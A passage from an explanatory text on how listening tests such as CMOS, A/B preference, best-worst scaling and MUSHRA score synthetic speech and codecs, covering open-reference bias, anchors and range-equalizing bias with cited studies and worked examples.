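Synthetic speech can more easily outscore a poor recording than a good one. F5-TTS scored +0.31 against the English recordings and +0.21 against the Mandarin ones, so listeners on average preferred the synthetic speech to the real speech. The English recordings came from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers reading sentences on their own equipment. Listeners were judging overall quality, and a clean synthetic clip may well sound better than a person talking into a cheap microphone. Unlike MUSHRA, CMOS can record such an improvement, but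 a positive score does not show that the synthetic speech sounds more human than real speech.

Scores on different scales cannot be converted by multiplication. A scale from -2 to +2 has only two grades of "better", so a listener may give +1 to two differences that they would have rated +1 and +2 on a scale from -3 to +3. Multiplying the scores by 1.5 gives both scales the same limits but does not recover the lost distinction.

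CMOS can also disagree with a MOS from the same study. Meng and colleagues ran both tests on VALL-E 2 and a faster version of MELLE. The faster MELLE had the higher MOS, 4.14 against 4.08, but the lower CMOS, -0.252 against -0.085. The MOS difference is much smaller than the margins of error, which are nearly 0.2 for each system, so it gives little reason to doubt the CMOS order. But the paper gives no margins for the CMOS values, so readers can't tell how reliable that order is.

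### The cost of comparing every pair

Six systems make 15 possible pairs. In general, N systems make

N × (N - 1) / 2

pairs, so ten systems make 45 and twenty make 190. With 40 sentences and 10 ratings for each pair of clips, comparing all six systems with one another takes 6,000 ratings. If each rating takes 25 seconds, that is about 42 hours of listening.

Most TTS papers avoid this by comparing every system with the same baseline. With six systems, including the baseline, there are only five pairs, and the listening time falls to about 14 hours. But the other five systems are never compared directly with one another, so a reader who wants to know whether system A beats system B must subtract one CMOS from another, and each has its own margin of error.

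Suppose 400 ratings of a system have a standard deviation of about 1.15, like the ten mixed ratings above. The confidence interval for its CMOS is then about ±0.11, and the interval for the difference between two such scores is about ±0.16 if the errors are independent. MELLE and VALL-E 2 scored -0.032 and -0.085 against recordings, a gap of 0.053. The standard deviation would have to be about a third as large for that gap to exceed the margin of error. Playing the two systems to listeners as a pair, or putting both on one MUSHRA page, would have been a more direct way to find out which is better.

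### A/B preference

An A/B preference test also uses pairs, but the listener only chooses the better clip. Some versions allow "no preference" as an answer. If listeners choose A in 60 of 100 trials, A's preference rate is 60%. If choices are independent, two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, so 100 trials are barely enough to establish a 60:40 preference.

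An A/B test counts every vote equally, so it doesn't matter how far apart the grades are. In the earlier case of six mild preferences for the system and four mostly stronger ones against it, an A/B test would put the system ahead with 60% of the votes, while CMOS puts it behind. A developer choosing a voice for a navigation app might care more about the strong dislikes, and would learn about them only from CMOS.

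Forcing a choice may reveal differences that a rating scale misses. Fora Soft, a video software company, calls paired choice the most sensitive method for very similar video clips, because a viewer who can't decide between a 3 and a 4 can almost always pick a favourite. This is general advice about video rather than an experimental result on speech, but it is plausible for speech too, since a CMOS listener who hears a faint difference can still answer "about the same". However, a forced choice makes listeners who hear no difference guess. Ten such listeners will split roughly five to five, as might ten listeners with opposed preferences.

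Researchers can turn a set of preferences into a ranking with a statistical model. The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a strength, s, and assumes that

probability that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A beats B 60% of the time, A's strength is 1.5 times B's. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A's strength is 2.25 times C's, and the model predicts that A will beat C in about 69% of trials. Thurstone's older model does a similar job by assuming that each clip's perceived quality varies between hearings along a bell curve.

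With such a model, the experimenter does not need to test every pair, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the systems. But the model places all the systems on a single scale, so it cannot represent circular preferences. If listeners preferred A to B for its clarity, B to C for its warmth and C to A for its rhythm, the model would give the three systems nearly equal strengths, even though listeners had a clear preference in every pair.

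### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, the listener hears a small set of clips, often four, and picks the best and the worst. If the clips are A, B, C and D, and the listener picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Two choices therefore settle five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C.

Three sets of four can include every pair of six systems at least once, for example A, B, C and D; A, B, E and F; and C, D, E and F. A listener would hear 12 clips, instead of the 30 needed to play the 15 pairs separately. Some pairs would remain unsettled each time, so the experimenter needs several listeners and should vary the sets.

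The simplest score is the difference between the number of times listeners picked a system as best and the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. A system that appeared 40 times, with 18 picks as best and 6 as worst, would score (18 - 6) / 40, or 0.3. Like A/B preference, this score ignores how large the differences in quality were. A clip that sounds slightly better than three excellent clips gets the same credit as one that sounds far better than three terrible clips.

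The task is also harder with speech than with written words or pictures. A reader can take in four words at a glance, but four seven-second clips take 28 seconds to play, and by the end the listener may have forgotten the first. Replaying the clips helps but uses up some of the time the method saves.

### Public voting leaderboards

Leaderboards apply paired preference on a much larger scale. On TTS Arena, which opened on the AI platform Hugging Face in 2024, a visitor enters a sentence, hears two unnamed systems read it, and votes for the better one. Leaderboards of this kind commonly convert the votes into ratings with a formula borrowed from chess, the Elo system:

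probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) - R(A)) / 400))

where R is a system's rating. This is the Bradley-Terry model in other units. Equal ratings mean an even chance, and a lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of votes. A system that leads by 100 points therefore still loses more than a third of its contests with the runner-up.

Visitors enter all kinds of sentences, including names, jokes and awkward punctuation, so developers can't prepare for a fixed test set. A popular site can also collect far more votes than a laboratory could afford. But the experimenter has little control over the listeners or their listening conditions. Some visitors listen on good headphones and others on a phone in a noisy room. Nobody has trained or screened them, and they may not resemble the people who will use the system. If each system reads in its own default voice, visitors may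 vote for the more attractive voice rather than the better synthesis.

A voting site also has no human recording of a sentence that a visitor makes up. The ratings are relative to the other systems in the pool, so they show which systems voters prefer but not how close any of them comes to human speech. The top-rated system could still sound obviously artificial.

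## What the open reference does to the scores

Listeners know which clip is the original in a MUSHRA test, but usually not in a CMOS test. This difference can help determine whether the synthetic or the human speech is rated higher.

### When a difference is a fault

A codec is meant to reproduce the original speech. If a speaker says "I never said that" with the stress on "that", and the codec moves the stress to "never", the codec has made a mistake, even if the result sounds pleasant. Listeners who haven't heard the original can't notice the mistake, so a codec test needs to include the original and label it as such.

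| What changed | In a codec | In a TTS system |
|---|---|---|
| A word | Fault | Fault |
| The stress or the pauses | Fault | Often just another good reading |
| The speaker's voice | Fault | Fault only if the system was imitating that speaker |
| Hiss in the recording has gone | Departure from the original | Improvement |

MUSHRA listeners usually rate basic audio quality, which counts all four changes against the system. In TTS tests, listeners therefore mark a clip down for differing from the open reference even when it sounds just as good, an error researchers call reference-matching bias.

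Newer generative codecs have some of the same problem. They store very little of the signal and fill in the rest with plausible speech, so their outputs "may meaningfully differ without perceptual degradation" (Lechler, Moradi and Balic, 2025, *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*). The paper's online MUSHRA test still requires every participant to rank the reference highest in a practice question within three attempts. This is sensible for a codec, because its output can't be more faithful to the input than the input itself, but in a TTS test the same requirement would exclude anyone who preferred the synthetic voice.

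### Opposite answers from MUSHRA and CMOS

The main evidence for reference-matching bias comes from Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, a study by researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and the company Gan.AI, which a journal published in revised form in 2025. They recruited 492 listeners for tests in Hindi and Tamil and collected 246,000 ratings, an average of 500 per listener. The listeners scored three TTS systems alongside human recordings. The researchers also ran a smaller test in English, and they compared the systems with the recordings in CMOS tests. (The study covered anchors and panel size as well.)

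One of the systems, StyleTTS 2, did badly against the recordings in MUSHRA and well against them in CMOS:

| | Recording, MUSHRA | StyleTTS 2, MUSHRA | Recording's lead | StyleTTS 2 against the recording, CMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 85.22 | 71.38 | 13.84 | +0.24 |
| English | 82.62 | 73.27 | 9.35 | +0.21 |

The MUSHRA gap in Tamil is more than half the width of one of the scale's five bands. The CMOS preference for the synthetic speech, +0.24, is mild. If listeners had used only the three middle grades, it would mean 24 more votes for the synthetic clip than for the recording in every 100 ratings. But the two tests disagree about which is better, so a reader who saw only the MUSHRA scores would conclude that StyleTTS 2 was well short of human speech, while one who saw only the CMOS score would conclude that it had surpassed human speech.

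Varadhan and colleagues argue that the open reference leads listeners to reward the clip that matches the recording labelled as the reference, so a system that sounds as good as that recording or better can't get credit for it.

Many listeners must have judged how the recording sounded, as well as whether it matched the open reference. A copy of the recording is easy to find among synthetic clips because it has the same pauses and melody as the reference. Listeners who only looked for the copy would have given it 100, as the ITU's instructions ask, but it averaged about 85 in Tamil and 83 in English.

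### Could both tests be right?

The two tests can disagree about the same clips even if the label has no effect on anyone. Suppose seven of ten listeners find the synthetic clip a touch better than the recording, and the other three find it much worse:

| | Synthetic clip, MUSHRA | Recording, MUSHRA | CMOS rating of the synthetic clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven listeners | 78 | 75 | +1 |
| Three listeners | 55 | 85 | -2 |
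| Average | 71.1 | 78.0 | +0.1 |

The recording scores 6.9 points higher in MUSHRA but scores lower in CMOS. In MUSHRA, a gap of 30 points counts ten times as much as a gap of 3, but in CMOS "better" counts only twice as much as "slightly better", so CMOS gives less weight to the minority who strongly prefer the recording.

Listeners in the two tests also answer different questions, so a synthetic voice that is cleaner than the recording could correctly be rated above it in CMOS and below it in MUSHRA.

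*Rethinking MUSHRA* treats CMOS as the truth and counts MUSHRA's disagreement with it as error. For a TTS developer this is a reasonable choice, because users of a navigation app will never hear the recording and don't care whether the voice matches it. But the choice isn't evidence that CMOS is right, and CMOS has its own weaknesses, including the order effects and the dependence on the quality of the baseline recording. Showing that listeners really heard StyleTTS 2 as the better speaker would require a third measure that depends on neither test.

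### Rejecting listeners who mark the recording down

The ITU's screening rule drops listeners who too often score the hidden reference below 90. In a codec test, these listeners have failed to recognize the only clip that is certain to be undamaged. But in a TTS test, they may have been careless or may have preferred the synthetic voice, and the rule drops them in either case.

In this invented panel of ten, six listeners favour the recording and four favour system A. All of them put system B last:

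| | Recording | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six listeners who favour the recording | 98 | 72 | 60 |
| Four listeners who favour system A | 70 | 85 | 65 |
| Average of all ten | 86.8 | 77.2 | 62.0 |
| Average after screening | 98 | 72 | 60 |

Screening removes the four listeners who favour A. The recording's lead over A grows from 9.6 points to 26, but the recording still ranks first, A second and B third. Screening therefore matters little to an experimenter who only wants to know whether A beats B.

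Screening can change the order when a system is close to the recording or better than it. If seven of the ten listeners had favoured A, the averages would have been 81.1 for A and 78.4 for the recording. Screening would leave only the other three listeners, and the recording would win by 98 to 72. Stricter screening makes it harder for any system to beat the recording, because every remaining listener has scored the recording near the top of the scale. A MUSHRA test with strict screening is a poor way to find out whether synthetic speech has surpassed human speech.

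The published averages suggest that the Tamil panel included many people whom the ITU would exclude. Under the ITU's rule, a listener may score the recording below 90 on at most 15% of pages. A listener who did so on 15% of pages and gave it 95 on the others would have to average about 30 on the low-scoring pages to bring their overall average down to the published 85.22. A score of 30 means "poor", and few people would rate a clean human recording that low so often. Strict screening would probably have raised the recording's score and made the disagreement with CMOS look even larger.

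### Hiding which clip is the reference

The simplest remedy that Varadhan and colleagues tried was to stop telling listeners which clip is the original. It stays on the page, unlabelled, so listeners must judge each clip by their own idea of good speech rather than by how closely it matches the original.

In Hindi, the recording's score fell from 84.18 to 76.39 when it was no longer labelled as the original, and this drop was larger than the TTS systems' gains. Listeners therefore seem to have been giving the recording several extra points because of its label. If they had mainly been marking synthetic clips down for being different, removing the label should have raised those clips' scores more than it lowered the recording's.

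Absolute scores are hard to interpret here, because removing the label also removes the fixed top of the scale. Listeners who no longer have to give one clip 100 may score every clip on the page lower, which would hide part of any gain for the systems. The gap between the recording and a system is safer to compare, and that gap narrowed.

However, the gap didn't close. The recording still led in most conditions, and the ranking of the systems hardly changed. If the label had caused the whole disagreement with CMOS, hiding it should have put StyleTTS 2 ahead on the MUSHRA page too. The label probably explains part of the disagreement, and the rest may come from how each scale weights strong preferences or from the other clips on the page.

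A low score for the recording does not by itself show that the systems have beaten it. *GS-Codec* (2026) reports a test in which unpaid volunteers, using their own headphones, scored speech codecs on ten short sentences. The hidden recording scored only 78.62, and one codec, running at about 6 kilobits per second, scored 77.67. A codec cannot be more faithful to a recording than the recording itself, so the low score must have another cause, such as equipment, inattention or reluctance to use the top of the scale. *Test Battery for Opus ML Codec Extensions* (Lechler and Wojcicki, 2026) reports an average of 98.3 for the original in another codec test, which used paid and screened native speakers. The choice of listeners and procedure can evidently move the recording's score by more than twice as much as hiding the label did in Hindi.

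### What listeners lose without a reference

Without a labelled original, listeners have to judge against their own standard, which may shift between pages. *MUSHRA test with open reference; and then without open reference* (Hannes, 2024), a post to a mailing list for hearing researchers, describes a test of spatial sound over headphones with no reference. The trends resembled those in comparable MUSHRA studies, but the ratings varied more and were less consistent. The ITU has a separate standard for tests without a reference, BS.2132, and recommends using expert listeners to reduce the variation.

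*Acoustic Transparency in Hearables* (Schepker, Denk and colleagues, 2020) offers a more direct comparison, using earphones that pass outside sound through to the wearer. Listeners rated the sound without a reference in one experiment and with the sound at the open ear as the reference in another. According to Biberger (2024), in the same mailing-list discussion, the 20 listeners were more reliable and better at telling the devices apart when they had the reference, though practice may have helped because that experiment came second. These earphones also have a correct output to match, as codecs do. It isn't clear that the benefit would carry over to TTS, where a reference makes ratings more consistent partly because listeners can agree on irrelevant differences from it.

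*Taut-MUSHRA* (Matano, Tagusari and colleagues, 2025) goes further than hiding the label. It proposes a version for modern TTS systems that drops both the hidden reference and the anchors and keeps only the relative scoring from 0 to 100. This version should separate similar systems better than the five-grade MOS, but it can't show how any of them compares with human speech, because the test includes none.

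### Replacing one judgement with a score sheet

Varadhan and colleagues' other remedy deals with a different source of error. With a single slider for overall quality, each listener decides how much each fault matters, so two listeners may score the same clip differently because one cares about pronunciation and the other about rhythm.

The researchers therefore wrote detailed guidelines and gave listeners a score sheet. Listeners assess each clip item by item instead of choosing a number from 0 to 100, and a formula turns their entries into a score. The formula weighs faults against one another in the same way for everyone, whereas listeners used to do this privately.

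The spread of listeners' scores fell by 43% and 53% in the reported comparisons, but the test took nearly twice as long. Whether the reduction justifies the extra time depends on whether these percentages refer to the standard deviation or to its square, the variance, because the number of ratings needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance. A 43% cut in the standard deviation would reduce the variance to about a third (0.57² ≈ 0.32), so the experimenter would need only a third as many ratings and would save considerable time even if each took twice as long. A 43% cut in the variance would still leave 57% of the ratings to collect, and doubling the time for each would cancel the saving.

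A smaller spread also helps only if the differences between systems shrink proportionally less. Suppose two systems are 10 points apart on the ordinary slider, with a standard deviation of 20. If the formula compresses the scores toward the middle of the scale, so that the gap becomes 5 and the standard deviation 10, the scores look twice as consistent but the test is no better at telling the systems apart.

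The formula also decides what good speech is. In an invented sheet, listeners mark each clip out of 10 for clarity, rhythm and liveliness. A synthetic clip gets 9, 6 and 5, and a human recording gets 7, 9 and 9:

| Weights for clarity, rhythm and liveliness | Synthetic clip | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 | 73 | 80 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 83 | 74 |

The winner changed with the weights, even though the listeners heard the same clips and filled in the same sheets. Varadhan and colleagues chose the weights in their own formula. Another laboratory could defend a different set, so a score from the sheet partly reflects its designers' view of what matters in speech. They could instead have estimated the weights by finding which combination of marks best predicts listeners' overall preferences, though that would again mean treating another test's results as the truth.

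Even so, the sheet is useful whatever the formula. Developers can see from it that a system loses its marks on rhythm and work on that, which they couldn't learn from a slider score of 71. Publishing the separate marks alongside the total would also let readers apply their own weights.

### Fluent speech with the wrong words

The case for keeping a reference comes from generative systems that clean up or rebuild damaged speech. When such a system can't identify a word, it may make one up, which researchers call a hallucination. The result can sound clear and pleasant even though the word is wrong.

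Saijo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge*, ran an ACR test, which has no reference, on the English clips in the challenge, a competition for software that repairs noisy and distorted recordings. A purely generative system, T13, came first of 22 entries with a MOS of 3.69. It also came last on speaker similarity, an automatic measure of whether the voice is still the same person's, and 21st on the share of characters that a transcription program got right. The program transcribed 67.9% of the characters correctly in T13's output, compared with 73.4% in the original noisy audio. The organizers point out that a test without a reference can hardly penalize a changed word or a changed voice.

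The comparison is a little unfair to T13, because the listeners heard only English while the automatic measures covered several languages. T13 did especially badly in Japanese, which was not in its training data. Sach, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing*, later ran the listening test in four languages, which allows a like-for-like comparison. They measured how closely the sequence of speech sounds in each output matched the clean original, where 1 is a perfect match. T1, the overall winner of the competition, is a discriminative system, a type that estimates the clean signal from the noisy one and is much less likely to invent speech.

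| | MOS, T1 | MOS, T13 | Match to the original sounds, T1 | Match to the original sounds, T13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| German | 3.06 | 3.23 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Chinese | 3.16 | 3.33 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 3.00 | 3.11 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

In every language, listeners rated T13 higher, though it got more of the speech sounds wrong. In Chinese, its output matched the original sounds no better than the untreated noisy audio did (0.56 against 0.59), yet its MOS was 3.33, against 1.84 for the noisy audio. The program that identifies the sounds makes mistakes of its own, but the pattern is too regular for those mistakes to explain it.

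Automatic predictors of listeners' ratings miss the same errors. *Are These Even Words?* (2025) examines a system that generates speech from silent video of a person's lips. A predictor that uses no reference rated the sound of the speech as good, although a comparison with the original speech showed that much of the content was missing.

In a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Lechler and Wojcicki prefer tests with a reference for generative codecs, because listeners can then check whether the codec has changed the words or the speaker's voice, as well as judge the sound.

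But a reference doesn't guarantee that listeners will catch wrong sounds. The same draft includes a rhyme test, in which people hear a word and choose between two that differ in one sound, such as "veal" and "feel". The established codec Opus, at 6,000 bits per second, scored 24.0 for quality and 86.3 for intelligibility. DRED, a generative extension to Opus that rebuilds lost audio from very little data, scored 41.1 for quality at 423 bits per second but only 80.9 for intelligibility. Listeners who could hear the original rated DRED higher for quality, even though it made words harder to tell apart. Sach and colleagues argue from their own results that ratings of generative systems need a separate measure of whether the sounds are right.

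### A reference for the words and the voice

All of this evidence comes from systems that are meant to preserve an original. It shows that listeners need a way to check the words, and also the voice if the system is supposed to imitate someone. It doesn't justify marking down a TTS clip for pausing in a different place from the reference.

An experimenter can supply that check without presenting any recording as the ideal. In the listening test for *AuraSE* (2026), a system for cleaning up speech, 15 experienced listeners compared each output with the noisy input, which let them hear what the person had said and who was speaking but was not a model of good sound. Under the instructions, a change of meaning or speaker counted as a hallucination. However, listeners gave a single grade from 1 to 5 for clarity, content, voice, hallucination, leftover noise and distortion together, so a faithful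 clip that hisses and a clean clip with a wrong word could both get a 3.

For TTS, the written sentence can serve the same purpose as the noisy input. A listener who reads the text while hearing the clip can spot a missing or altered word and still accept any sensible intonation. If the system imitates a particular speaker, a sample of that person saying something else lets the listener judge the voice without hearing a "correct" reading of the sentence. Asking separately about the words, the voice and the overall sound takes longer, but it keeps a pleasant voice from masking an invented word, and a good reading doesn't lose marks for differing from the reference.

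## Anchors and the other systems in the test

A clip's score in a MUSHRA test also depends on the anchors and competing systems on the same page. Replacing a bad anchor with a mediocre one, or dropping the weakest system, can change the scores of the remaining clips even though the clips themselves are the same.

### How to make the standard anchors

An anchor is a clip, such as a muffled one, that shows listeners what quality belongs in the lower part of the scale. Without a worse clip for comparison, a listener might spread the scores of three codecs from 40 to 90 even if all three reproduce a sentence almost perfectly.

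The experimenter makes the two compulsory anchors by passing the original recording through a low-pass filter, which removes everything above 3.5 kHz for the low anchor and above 7 kHz for the mid anchor. The ITU requires that the 3.5 kHz filter let the level vary by at most 0.1 decibels below the cut-off, about 1% in amplitude. The filter must also weaken the sound by at least 25 decibels at 4 kHz, to about an eighteenth of its amplitude, and by at least 50 decibels at 4.5 kHz, to about a three-hundredth.

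The anchors' cut-offs come from broadcasting. Broadcasters coordinated their staff over lines that carried sound up to 3.5 kHz and sent commentary over lines that carried it up to 7 kHz, so the engineers who designed the test were familiar with both levels of quality.

### What a good anchor should do

The ITU accepts that anchors can affect the results. It would like them to resemble the faults of the systems under test, and it asks for more research on anchors with the faults of current systems. For experimenters who design their own anchors, the standard lists six requirements:

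1. The order of the systems should be much the same as with the standard anchors.
2. Listeners should spread the systems over more of the scale than they do with the standard anchors.
3. The anchor should sound more like the systems under test than the standard anchors do, even if listeners then take longer to rate it.
4. Listeners should be able to make fine comparisons between systems of middling quality.
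5. The low and mid anchors should score about 20 to 30 points apart.
6. The amount of damage should depend little on the content of the recording.

The standard anchors probably do poorly on the last requirement for speech. Consonants such as "s" and "f" have much of their energy above 3.5 kHz, so the filter damages a sentence full of them more than a sentence full of vowels.

To check a new anchor against the first three requirements, a laboratory must also run the test with the standard anchors, which few will want to pay for. The first requirement also depends on the standard anchors producing the right order. A new anchor would fail if it changed the order by helping listeners notice a real difference that the muffled clips had obscured.

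The ITU also excludes listeners who too often score the mid anchor above 90. This is reasonable when the anchor is obviously damaged, but the more closely an anchor resembles a good system, the more often a careful listener will give it a high score and risk being excluded.

### Why muffled speech is a poor yardstick for synthesis

The pitch of an adult's speaking voice mostly stays below about 300 Hz, far below either cut-off, and filtering doesn't change the timing. A low-pass anchor therefore keeps the speaker's intonation, stress and pauses, and still sounds like a real person.

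Modern TTS usually sounds clean and bright, but its rhythm may be too regular or it may stress the wrong word. Listeners judging naturalness could reasonably prefer the low-pass anchor, which is muffled but is a recording of a real person.

This seems to have happened in the Hindi test by Varadhan and colleagues. The anchor, a recording with its high frequencies removed, averaged 70.81, higher than all three TTS systems, so it could not mark the lower part of the scale. For Tamil, the researchers used an anchor built to sound bad, which averaged 20.08.

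The 50-point gap is weaker evidence for the purpose-built anchor than it appears, because the two tests used different languages and different listeners. The anchor's own score is also the wrong thing to compare, since any clip that is bad enough will score 20. The purpose-built anchor is better if listeners separate the other systems more clearly or more consistently when it is on the page. To test this, an experimenter would have to take one set of clips in one language and randomly assign listeners to pages that differ only in the anchor.

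An anchor that sounds very bad may make the test less sensitive. If listeners rate it at 20 and every system sounds far better, they may put all the systems between 65 and 85 and leave most of the scale unused.

### Range-equalizing bias

Listeners have a habit of spreading their scores over the whole scale, which researchers call range-equalizing bias. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) repeats an earlier description of it as a "rubber ruler".

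A simple model shows what the bias does to a MOS. Suppose a listener has a private mark for each system, from 1 to 5, which doesn't depend on the other systems. If the listener stretched these marks to fill the scale, each system would get

stretched mark = 1 + 4 × (private mark - lowest private mark) / (highest private mark - lowest private mark)

Real listeners only go part of the way, so let the published score be halfway between the private mark and the stretched one. The same systems then score differently in three tests:

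| System | Private mark | P, Q, R and S | Without P | With T added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 1.5 | | 1.5 |
| Q | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| R | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| S | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| T | 4.8 | | | 4.9 |

Dropping P, the worst system, lowers Q's score by 1.3 points and leaves S's unchanged. Q is now the worst clip in the test, and listeners use the bottom of the scale for it. The gap between Q and S grows from 1.1 to 2.4 points. Adding the excellent system T lowers the scores of Q, R and S and brings them slightly closer together.

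### Removing the weaker systems

Cooper and Yamagishi tested how removing systems from a test affects real listeners' ratings. They began with an earlier test in which 304 people had rated 187 systems together. The systems covered more than a decade of TTS and voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, and some were recordings of human speech. Cooper and Yamagishi ranked all 187 by MOS, kept the best half, and repeated the halving until 11 remained. They then ran a new test at each stage. In all, 200 native English speakers took part, each in only one test.

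| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Significant differences among the top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original test) | 304 | 304 | 2 |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 11 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 17 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 25 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 25 |

Eleven systems make 55 pairs. The original test separated only two of those pairs, and the two smallest tests separated 25. Extra ratings can't be the main reason for the increase, because the 93-system test had fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original and still separated 11 pairs.

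The scores changed as the simple model predicts. In the original test, nobody gave any clip from the top 11 systems the lowest mark, but many listeners did when they heard only those 11. The score of the weakest of the 11, an entry from a 2011 competition, fell by 1.28 points. The largest falls in the other three tests were between 0.89 and 1.11 points. The best systems' scores barely changed, and a professional audiobook reader's score rose by up to 0.15 points.

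Part of the fall may be luck. The researchers chose the systems for their high scores in the original test, so any that were lucky there would probably do worse in a repeat. But if ratings scatter with a standard deviation of about 1, an average of 304 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.11, so luck might explain a tenth or two of a point. The new listeners may also have been stricter, though strictness alone would have lowered the audiobook reader's score too.

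Listeners kept some sense of absolute quality. In the 11-system test, where five of the "systems" were human recordings, the ratings still clustered towards the top of the scale, so listeners had not spread them across its full range.

The order of the systems changed as well. The rank correlation between the top 11's original scores and their new ones fell from 0.83 in the 93-system test to 0.31 in the 11-system test. The two pairs that the original test had separated stayed in the same order, and the systems that changed places were ones it had not separated. A ranking of similar systems from a very broad test is therefore mostly noise, and Cooper and Yamagishi advise researchers who want to separate similar systems to keep the range of quality narrow. In a narrow test, though, a good system can get a low score because the others are even better.

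### Adding better systems

Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, changed the mix in the other direction by adding better systems. They took the best system for each of the older technologies from the 2013 edition of the Blizzard Challenge, a long-running TTS competition, and had listeners rate these alongside four modern neural systems. The older systems scored a point lower than they had in 2013. Their order stayed the same, but according to Cooper and Yamagishi a significant difference between two of them disappeared, as one would expect if the better systems had pushed their scores closer together.

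*The Limits of the Mean Opinion Score for Speech Synthesis Evaluation* (2024), by the same three researchers, repeated and extended the 2013 test in four more experiments. ADAPT, the research centre where two of them work, summarises the work in *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*. The MOS was sensitive to the presence of worse systems as well as better ones. The team suggests relying on more robust methods such as MUSHRA until someone proposes a more informative test.

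MUSHRA's anchors at best partly prevent the other clips on the page from affecting scores. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier experiment in which researchers kept the anchors the same and varied the other clips. The scores still changed depending on whether most of those clips were good or bad. Anchors can fix a point or two on the scale, but listeners still seem to use the other clips to decide what the scores in between mean.

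The same bias may explain why scores for the TTS system Tacotron 2 have fallen over time. Cooper and Yamagishi found that it scored 4.53 in the original 2018 paper, which described its quality as close to natural speech, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 one. The three tests had different listeners, sentences and training data, so the bias can't explain the whole drop. But newer studies compare Tacotron 2 with newer systems, which may lower its score, and a developer who wanted a higher MOS could choose old systems for the comparison.

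Including a shared system in two tests doesn't fully solve the problem. In the invented example, S leads Q by 1.1 points in one test and 2.4 in another, although neither system has changed. A reader can trust a clear, significant ordering within one test much more than the size of the gap.

### Rating one system at a time

Lechler and Balić propose MUSHRA-1S (1S for "single stimulus"), a test that presents one system per page, with the same reference and the same anchor each time. Listeners never hear competing systems beside it, so those systems can't affect its score.

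The researchers then rescale the scores so that the anchor and the reference have the same values in every test. In a straight-line version of this correction,

rescaled score = A + (x - a) × (R - A) / (r - a)

where x is the system's score, a and r are the scores of the anchor and reference in the same test, and A and R are their agreed values. Suppose the agreed values are 24 and 98, but one group of listeners gives the anchor 30 and the reference 96. A system that scored 66 with them becomes 24 + 36 × 74 / 66, or about 64.

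The ITU warns against this kind of conversion. The caution is sensible because the formula assumes that listeners who rate the anchor generously also rate the system generously, in proportion. That assumption fails when a listener finds the anchor's kind of distortion unusually tolerable.

MUSHRA-1S takes more listening than a standard MUSHRA test at first, but less when a system is added later. To compare eight systems on one recording, a listener rates 11 clips on a standard page, including the hidden reference and two anchors. MUSHRA-1S takes eight pages of three clips, or 24 ratings. Adding a ninth system takes one more page of three clips in MUSHRA-1S and a new page of 12 in the standard test.

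To see how many ratings a clip needs, Lechler and Balić collected about 30 for each of 100 clips from an experimental codec of very uneven quality. The overall average settled after about six ratings per clip, and they suggest about 15 for a study that needs more precision.

### Two codecs that changed places

Lechler and Balić ran MUSHRA-1S and ordinary MUSHRA on the same clips. They used the Opus codec for the anchors instead of the ITU's muffled recordings, at 6 kilobits per second for the low-quality anchor and 9 kilobits per second for the higher-quality one.

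| Codecs | Anchor | MUSHRA-1S compared with MUSHRA |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions of Opus | Opus, 6 kbps | Same order, scores within 3.4 points |
| Four in-house codecs | Opus, 9 kbps | Scores within 0.5 points |
| Stablecodec, ESC, BigCodec and DAC | Opus, 6 kbps | Stablecodec fell below ESC |
| Stablecodec, ESC, BigCodec and DAC | Opus, 9 kbps | Stablecodec above ESC in both, no significant differences in score |

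MUSHRA-1S and ordinary MUSHRA mostly agree closely, but they differed on Stablecodec and ESC. With the low anchor, MUSHRA-1S put Stablecodec below ESC, while ordinary MUSHRA did not. The researchers looked for a mistake by collecting more MUSHRA ratings, checking for odd raters and differences in setup, and rerunning MUSHRA-1S for both codecs, but the result didn't change. With the higher anchor, Stablecodec scored above ESC in both tests.

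They suspect the cause is the distortions of Opus at 6 kilobits per second. On a MUSHRA-1S page, the listener can compare a codec only with the reference and the anchor, so a codec whose faults resemble the anchor's might look worse than an equally good codec with different faults. On an ordinary MUSHRA page, the listener can also compare Stablecodec and ESC directly, and the anchor did not change their order.

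This explanation does not account for Stablecodec also scoring below ESC in an ACR test, which has no anchor on the page. The ACR listeners did hear an Opus clip at 6 kilobits per second as a hidden attention check, but one clip among two dozen is unlikely to have had the same effect as an anchor on every page. Lechler and Balić do not explain this result.

The higher anchor also lowered the codecs' scores and spread the scores of ESC, Stablecodec and BigCodec further apart, as range-equalizing bias would when the bottom of the range moves up. But at the top, the scores of BigCodec and DAC ended up closer together. The researchers attribute this to the reference, which had a wider frequency range and sounded much better than any of the codecs.

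The recommendation to choose an anchor and a reference that closely bracket the systems' expected quality is good advice for separating systems, but the best anchor for today's codecs will be too poor for better ones. When a laboratory replaces the anchor, its new scores will no longer be comparable with the old ones. If two systems finish within a few points of each other in MUSHRA-1S, it makes sense to have listeners rate them on the same page before announcing a winner.

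### A shared test for speech codecs

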